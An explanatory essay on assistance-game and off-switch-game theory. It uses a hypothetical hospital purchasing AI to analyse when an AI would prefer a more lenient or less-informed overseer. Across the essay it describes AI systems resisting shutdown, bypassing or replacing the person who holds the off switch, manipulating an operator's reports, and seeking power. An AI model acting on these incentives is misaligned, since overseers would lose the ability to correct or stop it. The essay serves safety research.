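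The other part is the reward parameter $\theta$, which is described as "static" in the definition. It is drawn once, and $T$ produces only the next world state, so neither player can change $\theta$.

A modeller could still include Ada's job in the state by recording who signs the hospital's orders. Suppose the AI can get Ben appointed to sign them. Ada is still the player $H$, and her $\theta$ still determines the reward, so the AI gains only if the appointment gets Ada more of what she wants. The robot in an assistance game has no desires of its own that could lead it to work against the human, as an employee's desires can in economics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute all misalignment in their setting to the robot's ignorance of $\theta$.

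The AI has other reasons to replace Ada only if we relax the assumptions. None of the published assistance games discussed here includes a change of principal, so the calculations about replacement below are inferences from their formulas.

### If the reward parameter changes with the occupant

Suppose we redraw $\theta$ whenever a new person takes over the principal's role, and each period's reward uses the current value. This occupant-at-the-time scoring gives the AI a reason to prefer people who are easier to satisfy.

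In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot helps a human make office supplies, and $\theta$ is the weight she puts on paperclips, between 0 and 1. Making $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is worth $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If Ada values both equally ($\theta = 0.5$), the best it can do is 50 of each, for a reward of 50. If Ben wants only paperclips ($\theta = 1$), it can make 90 for a reward of 90. Replacing Ada with Ben gains 40 per round, not counting any reward lost in making the swap. The robot makes fewer items for Ben, but each is worth 1 to him, while each item it makes for Ada is worth only 0.5 to her. If the reward were still calculated with Ada's $\theta$ after the swap, the 90 paperclips made for Ben would be worth only 45, and the swap would lose 5.

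In this calculation the AI already knows both people's wishes, so it doesn't replace Ada to learn anything. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent with the same kind of motive in their grid, where a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The agent knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so asking gave it no new information. It still walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, although this reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5, because its reward function would become "banker" only if it heard her answer.

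The parameter can also change without creating this incentive. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which $\theta$ may differ in every round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The hospital fits this model if Ada will retire after round ten and Ben will succeed her whatever the AI does. The AI can't gain by bringing Ben in early, because none of its actions in the model can change when he takes over.

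For these games, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning methods for the human and the assistant. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence of wishes. The researchers also prove fundamental limits to learning when later wishes can depend on earlier play, a case that would include replacement. Those limits concern an adversary who picks each new set of wishes to make the assistant fail, so they show that good assistance is hard to guarantee in that setting, not that an assistant would try to influence the wishes.

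### If someone else reports Ada's wishes

Now suppose $\theta$ stays Ada's, but the AI can choose who tells it about $\theta$. Ada wants either the cheapest gloves or ethically sourced ones, and the AI thinks the two are equally likely. An order is worth 1 if it matches her wishes and 0 if it doesn't. Ada fills in order forms carelessly, so her signals are right only 70% of the time. After she ticks "ethical", Bayes' rule gives

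$$P(\text{ethical} \mid \text{tick}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.7,$$

so following her signals is worth 0.7 per order.

The AI believes that Ben, who has worked with Ada for years, would report *her* wishes correctly 90% of the time. It therefore estimates that replacing Ada with Ben as the source of its signals would serve her better, by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 per order before costs.

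But suppose Ben reports his own wishes, which are unrelated to Ada's. His reports then match what she wants only half the time, so each order is worth 0.5 to her and the replacement loses 0.2. If the AI is unsure which description of Ben is correct and puts probability $q$ on the favourable one, it expects each order to be worth $0.9q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 + 0.4q$, which is more than 0.7 only if $q$ is above one half. The danger is that an AI could be confident Ben speaks for Ada because its designers assumed that anyone in the principal's role does.

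Such an AI may never find out that it is wrong. While Ada and Ben are both giving signals, his reports should agree with hers 66% of the time if he is reporting her wishes and 50% of the time if he isn't, so the AI could tell which is true after a few hundred orders. Once Ada has gone, the AI has nothing to compare his reports with. The robot in the original game can't check them against its reward either, because its policy depends only on states and actions. But the assistant in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' version sees the reward after each round, so if that reward still reflected Ada's wishes, it could discover that Ben's reports don't predict them.

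The AI also has better ways to get the information. If Ada can answer the same question nine times, with independent errors, the majority of her answers is right about 90% of the time, which is as good as one report from Ben. The AI could also consult Ben while Ada remains the principal, which is also worth 0.9, so removing her adds nothing. But Ben is more likely to be right when the two disagree, so the AI would always follow him, and Ada's signals would never change an order even though she was formally still in charge.

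Researchers have studied the choice of informant directly, though not as a choice of principal. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, model an agent that can either act or pay to ask a teacher which of two items is better. A teacher with rationality $\beta$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta U(i)}}{e^{\beta U(i)} + e^{\beta U(j)}},$$

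where $U$ is the hidden utility. At $\beta = 0$ the answer is a coin toss, and at high $\beta$ it is almost always correct.

In their main test, the agent recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors, with $\beta$ of 0, 0.01 and 50, which kinds of paper would be relevant. Over 20 tasks with 25 runs each, an agent that could choose whom to ask earned more than one that was assigned a professor at random. The agent with random professors typically failed to find the best conference. A less accurate professor is sometimes the better choice. A very accurate one reveals only which item is better, but a noisier one's mistakes also show by how much, because people make more mistakes when two items are close in value. Ada's carelessness could therefore sometimes make her more informative than Ben.

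Freedman and colleagues describe their problem as a class of assistance games in which several teachers act only when asked. The agent can't remove any of the teachers, and they all share one utility function. The assumption of a shared utility function makes it safe to choose the most informative teacher, but it is false if Ben reports his own wishes. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) also assumes that the agent knows each teacher's error rate in advance. Freedman and colleagues instead show how to estimate these rates from the teachers' answers, but consistent answers alone can't show whose wishes someone is reporting.

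### Whether Ada anticipates the AI

The 70% figure depends on taking Ada's carelessness as fixed. Whether that is reasonable depends on what counts as solving the game. A *best response* is the robot policy that earns the most reward given a fixed human policy. A *joint solution* is a pair of policies chosen together, so the human takes into account how the robot will interpret her actions.

The office-supplies example shows the difference. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot starts. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, which is worth 50. In the joint solution,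 she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward parameters, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise found that a robot learned more from a simulated human who picked routes to teach it than from one who headed straight for the highest reward.

In the hospital example, an AI computing a best response compares Ada's fixed 70% accuracy with Ben's supposed 90%, so its incentive to replace her is 0.2 before costs. In a joint solution, Ada knows that the AI will act on her forms and may fill them in more carefully. If that raises her accuracy to 90%, the incentive disappears. If she can tell the AI exactly what she wants at no cost, no other informant can add anything.

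A joint solution also changes who decides. Suppose Ada can block Ben's appointment. She and the AI have the same reward, and $\theta$ is the only thing she knows that it doesn't, so she does best by allowing the appointment when it serves her wishes and blocking it otherwise. The AI never gains by overriding her. This result depends on their beliefs about Ben being right, because the game gives them the same beliefs about everything except $\theta$. If those beliefs are wrong, Ada may let herself be replaced by someone who ignores her.

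The optimal pair of policies requires both players to follow a coordinated plan, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming a human to follow one "clearly infeasible". In practice, designers usually fit a model of how people behave and train the AI to respond to it.

### AssistanceZero: a best response at scale

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, did this in a much larger game than earlier researchers had managed. A human and an AI assistant build a house together in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions that each hold one of ten block types (including air). The reward parameter is the blueprint, which the human can see and the assistant can't. There are about $10^{400}$ possible blueprints, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement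 or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

The researchers first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from rewards. The resulting assistants did little or nothing, because most of their early guesses about where a block belonged were wrong and they learned not to build. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its neural network predicts the blueprint, another predicts what the human will do next, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses both predictions to plan ahead.

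The human in training was also a model. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight ways of modelling them. They chose a combination of imitation and planning that predicted people's actions well and built at about their speed. When the assistant worked with this human model, it built 26% of the house and reduced the number of times the model placed or broke a block from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced that number only to 241.

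The trained assistant also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer building actions with it than when they worked alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When the trained assistant built walls too tall and the person broke one block, it worked out the right height and broke the other extra blocks itself.

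The human stays the same throughout a game. The human model can represent a mixture of more and less skilled builders, so the assistant may have to work out how skilled its human is, but it has no action that would bring in someone else. If it had such an action, the shared reward could favour using it even if the blueprint stayed the same, because the human also builds. After five minutes, the real participants working alone had completed 42% of a house, while one of the rejected human models, trained purely for reward, had completed 96%. In a short game, replacing a slow builder with a fast one who has the same blueprint would produce more reward.

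Laidlaw and colleagues come closest to discussing replacement in a footnote. To help PPO learn, they tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed. They warn that this approach no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the human from building in order to place the blocks itself. With the shared reward, a correct block counts the same whoever places it, so the assistant gains nothing by taking over work the human would have done just as well.

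### Corrigible assistance in one round

During training, AssistanceZero responds to a human who doesn't adapt to it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a human who chooses her actions with the robot's interpretation in mind. They look for games in which her first informative action can completely reveal her goal.

In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two more to place. One shape needs both blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top. The human moves first, and each correct block earns 1 while each incorrect one loses 1. Suppose Ada wants the first shape, but the robot thinks there's only a probability $b = 0.2$ of that. She places a block at the side. A robot that interprets this literally, as the move of someone building alone, reasons that a person who wanted the second shape would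 also have done this half the time. Its belief in the first shape rises to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b} = \frac{0.4}{1.2} \approx 0.33,$$

which is still below one half, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If Ada starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, and the result is the same wrong shape. Whenever $b$ is below one third, nothing she can do will get her the shape she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible.

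In the paper's alternative, the robot assumes that Ada expects a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Such a robot is slightly more likely to do the right thing for the first shape if she starts with a block at the side, and for the second if she starts with one on top. A perfectly rational Ada would act on even a slight advantage, so the robot can infer the first shape with certainty from a block at the side. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal joint solution if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The robot is corrigible in the sense that the human can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed at first.

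The proof assumes one human with one fixed goal, so it doesn't let her identity vary either. Their rewards still allow us to calculate how much the AI would gain from a perfect informant, which would raise the expected reward to 2.0. With $b = 0.2$, the four combinations of human and robot are worth:

| | Robot interprets her moves literally | Robot expects her to signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ada builds as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
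| Ada signals | 1.6 | 2.0 |

A literal robot would gain 0.4 from someone who could tell it Ada's goal, whether or not Ada was trying to signal it. If Ada signals and the robot expects her to, it would gain nothing. The lower reward of 1.2 occurs when the robot expects signals but Ada isn't sending any. If she wants the second shape and happens to start at the side, this robot is certain that she wants the first.

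Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier work that questioned whether robots should interpret people this way, since a robot may be wrong about whether a person intends to teach. They reply that this interpretation makes a robot more responsive to human actions even if its model of the human is inaccurate. Their evidence is calculations on the block example rather than a study with people, and in the table the more responsive robot does worse when Ada builds as if she were alone. That robot would also have no reason to look for a better informant, because by its own model it already understands her perfectly.

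## When does an AI prefer an overseer less likely to shut it down?

An AI that believes it already understands Ada doesn't need a better informant, but it may prefer a more lenient overseer. Whenever Ada stops an order that the AI thinks she would have wanted, it counts the stop as a loss to her. The off-switch game lets us calculate when these losses outweigh the benefit of her stopping bad orders.

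The robot in that game can act at once, switch itself off or wait for the human's decision, and acting at once covers any way of bypassing her, including disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write its incentive to wait as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\},$$

where $\pi^H(U_a)$ is the probability that she lets through an action worth $U_a$ to her. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the most the robot can get without her.

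If the human is perfectly rational, $\Delta$ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose the purchasing AI is 95% sure that an order is worth 10 to Ada, and thinks it is otherwise worth −10. Ordering at once is worth 9. If Ada never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 9.5, because she would stop a bad order, so $\Delta$ is 0.5. At 50% confidence, ordering at once is worth 0 and waiting is worth 5, so $\Delta$ is 5. The more confident the AI is, the less it gains by leaving the decision to her, and at 100% it gains nothing.

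Real people sometimes stop good actions and let bad ones through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. For milder errors, they use a *noisily rational* human, whose mistakes become rarer as more depends on the decision:

$$\pi^H(U_a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U_a/\beta}}.$$

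As $\beta$ approaches 0 she stops making mistakes, and as it grows her decisions approach coin tosses. If the robot's belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU_a}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The positive term is large when the robot is unsure and her approval depends closely on what the action is worth. The negative term is what her overrides would cost if they struck at random, like lightning. A confident robot with a careless human therefore does better to bypass her. If it is completely certain what the action is worth, only a perfectly rational human is worth waiting for.

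Designers could make the robot less confident than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot sold to customers with varied wishes produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Adding a choice of overseer

The following calculation extends the off-switch game by letting the AI choose who holds the switch.

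An order is worth +10 to Ada with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise. An overseer of accuracy $a$ makes the right decision about any order with probability $a$, whether the order is good or bad. A stopped order is worth 0. Sending orders to this overseer is therefore worth

$$10pa - 10(1-p)(1-a) = 10(p + a - 1)$$

per order. A perfect overseer has $a = 1$ and is worth $10p$. Someone who approves everything is worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1)$. Suppose Ada's accuracy is 0.8, while Ben signs whatever the AI sends him:

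| AI's confidence $p$ | Ada ($a = 0.8$) | Ben, who approves everything | A perfect overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Ben is worth $10(p-a)$ more to the AI than Ada, so the AI prefers him exactly when its confidence in its orders, $p$, exceeds her accuracy, $a$. At 95% confidence, it expects her to stop 23 of every 100 orders, 19 of them good. So even after she stops an order, it thinks there's an 83% chance that she would have been glad of the result.

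With Ben as overseer, the AI gets the same value as it would by bypassing Ada, so replacing her with him is another way to disable the switch. This tactic matters most when the switch itself is well protected. For example, the hospital's software might refuse any order without a signature but leave the AI able to influence who signs.

The AI prefers a perfect overseer to Ben at every level of confidence below 100%, so it doesn't want leniency for its own sake. But at 95% confidence the perfect overseer is worth only 0.5 more than Ben, and the original game assumes that waiting doesn't reduce an order's value. If careful overseers take long enough to reduce the value of each order by 1, and Ben signs at once, the perfect overseer is worth 8.5 and the AI prefers Ben to her as well. The same delay lowers the confidence above which it prefers Ben to Ada from 80% to 70%.

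The AI can prefer Ben even if he rejects some orders. Suppose he approves 95% of good orders and half of the bad ones. He is then worth $10(0.95p - 0.5(1-p))$, which is more than Ada is worth once $p$ exceeds two thirds. An AI with such a preference could recommend a conscientious but less strict colleague, and the hospital board might see nothing wrong with him.

In the noisily rational model, the overseer's accuracy rises with the stakes. If Ada is right 80% of the time about orders worth ±10, the same $\beta$ makes her right 94% of the time at ±20 and 98% at ±30. An AI with 95% confidence would then prefer Ben for the smaller orders and Ada for the largest. This is reassuring only if people judge important matters better, and they may not, since a ten-year equipment contract may be harder to assess than a box of gloves.

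### If the AI's confidence is misplaced

First-occupant scoring doesn't remove this incentive, because the table values every order by Ada's wishes. The AI prefers Ben because it expects his leniency to get Ada more of what she wants, not because it is looking for someone who wants less. If $p$ is right, her orders will be worth 9.0 to her instead of 7.5, although these figures leave out any value she places on being in charge.

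If $p$ is wrong, the same preference is dangerous. Suppose the AI is 95% confident that each of its orders is good, but only half are. It replaces Ada with Ben expecting to gain 1.5 per order, and loses 3 per order instead. If only 30% of its orders are good, they are worth an average of −4 with Ben in charge, compared with +1 under Ada.

Ada's decisions could reveal the error, because when half the orders are bad she stops 50% of them, not the 23% that the AI expects. But the AI might conclude that Ada is bad at her job, since she would also stop half the orders if 95% of them were good and she decided by tossing a coin. The AI can't tell from her stops alone which explanation is right, and only its own error would be a reason to keep her. Once Ben is in charge, he lets every order through, so the AI can no longer discover the error, because the human's decisions are its only source of information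 about the objective in the off-switch game.

Misplaced confidence can come from a bug. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) presents several small games in which the AI's reward function may contain an error that the AI doesn't know about. The human recommends an action, and the AI decides whether to follow the recommendation. The AI can take a safe route worth 1 to her or a risky route worth $2 - 52\theta$, where the reward parameter $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. The AI has the correct reward function 90% of the time, but otherwise has one with the wrong sign, $2 + 52\theta$, which makes the risky route appear to be worth 2 or 54. The faulty AI takes this route whatever the human recommends, because even knowing $\theta$ wouldn't change its choice.

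In 5% of cases, the reward function is faulty and $\theta = 1$. The loss of 50 in those cases contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human recommends. Giving her a shutdown instruction to use on the risky route doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores it too.

Carey then hard-codes the AI to shut down when instructed. The human can now recommend the safe route and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. The human gets 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it doesn't, so her expected value is 0.9.

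This success depends on the AI passing through the state that contains the button. If the AI can bypass that state, the expected value becomes negative again. The AI assumes that the human recommends the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Under the faulty reward function, shutting down is never the best action, so the AI expects a shutdown order only by mistake, but even that small risk gives it a reason to avoid the button. Carey also tries a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even the correct version shut down and reduces the expected value to 0. A form of compensation called utility indifference, which Carey also tries, fails if avoiding the button brings the AI even a trivial gain.

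Replacing the person at the button would have the same effect as bypassing the button. Carey's games keep the same human throughout, but a faulty AI is as safe from shutdown when Ben is the overseer and never presses the button as when there is no button. The hard-coded rule would still be in force, and the AI would shut down if Ben told it to. This could make replacement harder to detect. An engineer might notice that the AI had found a way around the button, but with Ben as overseer, the button would pass every test.

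Carey concludes that a shutdown button shouldn't rely on the AI's entire reward function and prior being correct, since it is meant to work when other precautions have failed. A better design would be a small module that can override everything else and is simple enough to verify. The AI should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. In the hospital example, the AI would also need to have no incentive to change who operates the module.

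Another of Carey's examples suggests how an AI could miss such a change. Under an earlier proposal, the AI follows the human's recommendations for a while and then checks how well its model predicted them. Carey imagines an AI that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one. When the human repeatedly chooses the good action, the AI counts every prediction as correct, so it passes the check and keeps doing harm. Similarly, an AI that represents only "the overseer's decision", and not who made it, might not distinguish Ben's approvals from Ada's.

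Carey chose the payoffs to show that this failure is possible, so they don't indicate how likely it is. But they show that the theorems about deference depend on the AI having correct beliefs about the reward, and it is least likely to have them when someone needs to press the shutdown button.

### Fully updated deference

Even without a fault, $p$ can overtake $a$, because an AI that learns from Ada becomes more confident while her accuracy may stay the same. Suppose orders of a certain kind are either all good or all bad, the AI starts out 50% confident that they are good, and Ada's errors are independent. After she approves one order, $p$ rises to 0.8, and the AI is indifferent between her and Ben. After she approves a second, $p$ rises to 0.94, and the AI prefers Ben for all further orders of that kind.

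Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a general version of this argument under the name *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has three equally likely theories of what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI can now rule out blue paperclips, but it has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two.

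Supporters of assistance games say the AI should let the programmer switch it off. Humans would then pursue what they really want. If this achieves at least 50% of the AI's final objective, shutdown is better for the AI than guessing between two theories. With a million theories, even a tiny fraction would be enough.

Yudkowsky objects that the AI can instead refuse to be switched off, keep learning until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory. This is better by the AI's own objective than either guessing or shutting down. Such an AI values human decisions only as information, so once it has fully updated on everything it can learn from people, it has no reason to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. If the robot has other sources of information about the objective, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it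 needs, and then decide for itself whether to act.

Whether this is harmful depends on what the AI ends up believing. If its method of inferring wishes from behaviour is correct, it will end up doing what Ada wants, and she loses little by being unable to stop it. If the method is wrong, the AI may become certain of something false. In one version of the story in Astral Codex Ten, the method is so bad that the AI always wants paperclips and defers to people only on the colour. It asks people their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills them all and makes red paperclips.

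Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, replied that the AI would allow shutdown after all, for the reasons in that paper. He argued that the AI starts with a weak prior over possible human utility functions and converges gradually. Until it has converged, it can still learn from Ada's decisions, so deferring to her has some value. He also objected to the complaint that assistance games merely move the problem by requiring designers to specify a correct rule for learning values instead of the values themselves. He compared this to square roots, where writing down an algorithm and proving that it works is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number.

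Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is probably much simpler than a complete description of human preferences. But he replied that an AI wouldn't let people shut it down whether its rule was perfect or imperfect, and that with an imperfect rule it would also pursue the wrong goal.

The two positions are easier to reconcile early in learning than late. The formula for $\Delta$ supports Russell while $\sigma$ is large and Ada is reasonably accurate. As $\sigma$ approaches 0, the benefit of waiting for her disappears, and any mistakes she makes become a reason not to wait. A broad prior that includes her true wishes would delay this and make the final result safer, but Carey doubts that designers can reason over every possible world and value function without approximations, any of which might introduce an error.

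When an AI changes overseer, the order of events matters as well as the final result. An AI that learns its objective from its overseer, Ada, has a reason to keep her while it is learning and to replace her afterwards. The board would see the AI behave well towards Ada for months and consult her about everything, then argue for appointing someone who interferes less.

### When Ada and the AI know different facts

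Ada may still be useful to an AI that knows her wishes perfectly, because she may know facts that it doesn't, such as that a supplier is about to go bankrupt. In the original game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) instead lets each player see only part of the situation.

In their main example, an AI has obtained some code to delete files from a user's computer. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code is legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

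| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for the user's approval, her best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The best policy for both therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and shares the AI's payoffs.

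Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, the better-informed player can make every decision without loss. But an AI may defer less as the human learns more, as a variant of the example shows. It divides version 1.0 into 1.0 and 1.1 and changes the payoffs. When the user can see only the first digit, the AI waits every time and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the full version number, the best policy has the AI act alone on one of two kinds of code, and the average rises to 4/3.

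An AI may defer less to a user who knows more, because asking her is also a signal. If the AI asks only about some kinds of code, the user learns something about the code from being asked. Her new knowledge makes a different signal more useful, and sending that signal may require the AI to ask less often. Garber and colleagues find that limiting communication between the players can also reduce deference. But if the AI can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her.

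Their closest result to a choice of overseer concerns a human who ignores this signal. She decides by what she can see herself, without asking why the AI brought the matter to her. They justify this model partly with experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand usually reason only one or two steps ahead. Their example has six equally likely cases, and we can apply it to the hospital by letting the overseer see the row and the AI see the column:

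| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

Ada can distinguish all three rows. She refuses in row 2, because the average of +2 and −3 is negative, and approves only in row 1. With her, the AI can get an average of at most 1/3. Ben recognises only the disasters in row 3. The average over the other two rows is positive, so he approves in both. The AI then proposes orders in column A, switches itself off in column B, and gets an average of 1/2.

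In the original example, there is one human, who can have better or worse information, and Garber and colleagues note that the AI could have an incentive to give her the worse information. If the AI can choose between Ada and Ben, it has the same incentive to choose Ben. He approves more orders than Ada because he understands less, and the AI can use its own knowledge to avoid the cases where his approval would do harm.

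The incentive disappears if Ada takes the signal into account. If she knows that the AI proposes orders only in column A, she can safely approve rows 1 and 2 and also get 1/2. A hospital could reduce the AI's reason to prefer an ignorant overseer by explaining to Ada when the AI asks for approval, but only if she can trust the explanation. Ben's 1/2 also depends on the AI's good judgement, since he would approve the order worth −3 if the AI proposed it.

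### Distorting what the overseer reports

An AI can also make its overseer's instructions less reliable without replacing her. Carey and Everitt give an example in which an assistance-game AI has a reason to do this, even though it is trying to maximise the human's utility.

The operator wants one of three things, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with equal probability, and the AI must choose the corresponding action. If the AI leaves her alone, she reports her wish accurately. It then earns an expected utility of 2/3 by obeying her. If it manipulates her, her report shifts up by one, with 2 becoming 0. An AI that knows this can reverse the shift and recover her true wish. Under the example's payoffs, this earns more than 2/3, so the AI manipulates her.

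Carey and Everitt then introduce another operator, whose report responds differently. An AI that decodes with the wrong model of the operator gets −2/3, which is worse than the 0 it would get by shutting down. The honest policy of leaving her alone and doing what she asks would get 2/3 with either operator. The AI passes up this policy because it is confident that it knows which operator it has.

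The example also shows that an assistance-game AI may not need its overseer's instructions to be right. Someone who always asked for the opposite of what Ada wanted could inform the AI just as well as Ada, provided it could decode their answers and was free to disobey them. Under the AI's model, replacing Ada would appear harmless, and the AI would intend to do the opposite of everything the new overseer told it to do.

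Carey and Everitt's alternative is a standard called *shutdown instructability*, which has three requirements:

- The AI shuts down whenever the human asks.
- It ensures that the human is *vigilant*, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the AI continue is worse than stopping it.
- People can always shut it down without suffering a net loss, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

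They prove that an AI meeting this standard has a non-negative expected value for the human, and that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to *non-obstruction*. This means that even if the human's wishes and behaviour changed, she would be no worse off with the AI running than with it shut down, as long as the change didn't undermine her vigilance. An AI that manipulates someone can fail this test even if it correctly guesses when she wants it to stop. In their chatbot example, such an AI shuts down at the right times, but if the human came to care only about being obeyed, its value to her would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

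At the hospital, the requirement of vigilance would rule out Ben, who never asks for a shutdown even when he should, but it wouldn't necessarily protect Ada. Carey and Everitt define vigilance by how a person behaves, and an AI meets the standard only in relation to a particular human. If Ada sometimes lets through an order that she should have stopped, an AI that must ensure vigilance has to act, perhaps by informing her better, giving up the orders she misjudges, or arranging for a stricter successor. Carey and Everitt accept that their standard allows an AI to manipulate someone into vigilance if other benefits make up for the harm. An overseer can also be too cautious and still count as vigilant, even if they always order a shutdown.

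Vigilance is difficult to build into a real system because its definition includes the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who knew this function could simply tell the AI to maximise it. They suggest approximating vigilance with methods that don't require knowing the function, such as training AI advisers to debate a plan's merits in front of the human.

### Objectives that have nothing to do with the overseer

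In the off-switch game, Ada's decisions are evidence about the AI's objective, which gives it some reason to keep her as its overseer. An AI whose objective is simply to minimise delivery times has no such reason, because her power to stop it is useful only if she happens to prevent delays.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that in many Markov decision processes, most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids deactivation and keeps the agent's options open. Turner calls this behaviour power-seeking, though it requires no desire for power, because having more options usually makes it easier to reach whatever outcomes the agent is rewarded for.

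As a simplified example of how this could apply to a choice of overseer, suppose the hospital's purchasing could settle into any of ten long-run arrangements. Ada would stop the AI before it reached six of them, while Ben would allow all ten. If we give each arrangement a random reward from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. For 60% of the resulting reward functions, the best arrangement is one that only Ben allows. For the other 40%, the AI does equally well with either overseer. If Ada allowed only one arrangement, the 60% would rise to 90%. This resembles another of Turner's results, that a larger proportion of possible settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

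Turner's results also cover non-optimal decision-making procedures, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. Many useful training methods have this property, so an AI wouldn't have to be a perfect planner to tend to favor the overseer who leaves more options open.

These theorems are about most reward functions, and designers don't choose reward functions at random. If they succeed in giving the AI an objective that values Ada's oversight, that objective is one of the exceptions. An AI with one of the other objectives might also leave her in place if it would lose more than it gained by replacing her. Turner goes further than the theorems and expects that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

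A stricter overseer can leave an AI more options than a lenient one. Ada may reject one plan in five but have the authority to build a warehouse, hire staff and sign contracts abroad, while Ben may approve every plan but have a budget that covers only gloves. An AI that benefits from having more options could then prefer to keep Ada, even though she is more likely to shut it down.

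## Does maximising a principal's empowerment favour a more capable principal?

In that last case, Ada remains the principal because her authority leaves the AI with more options. An *empowerment* objective rewards the AI for its principal's options instead of its own. Ada's budget still counts in her favour, but anything that Ben can do and she can't counts in his.

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a quantity that animals might seek because it helps them survive. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach new places, high status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. All three increase control over what happens next, which can be measured with information theory.

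### Measuring options in bits

Klyubin and colleagues treat actions as messages that travel through the world and arrive at the agent's own senses. The *mutual information* between actions and results is how much the result reveals, on average, about which action led to it. This depends on how often the agent takes each action. *Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any mix of actions could achieve, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to results:

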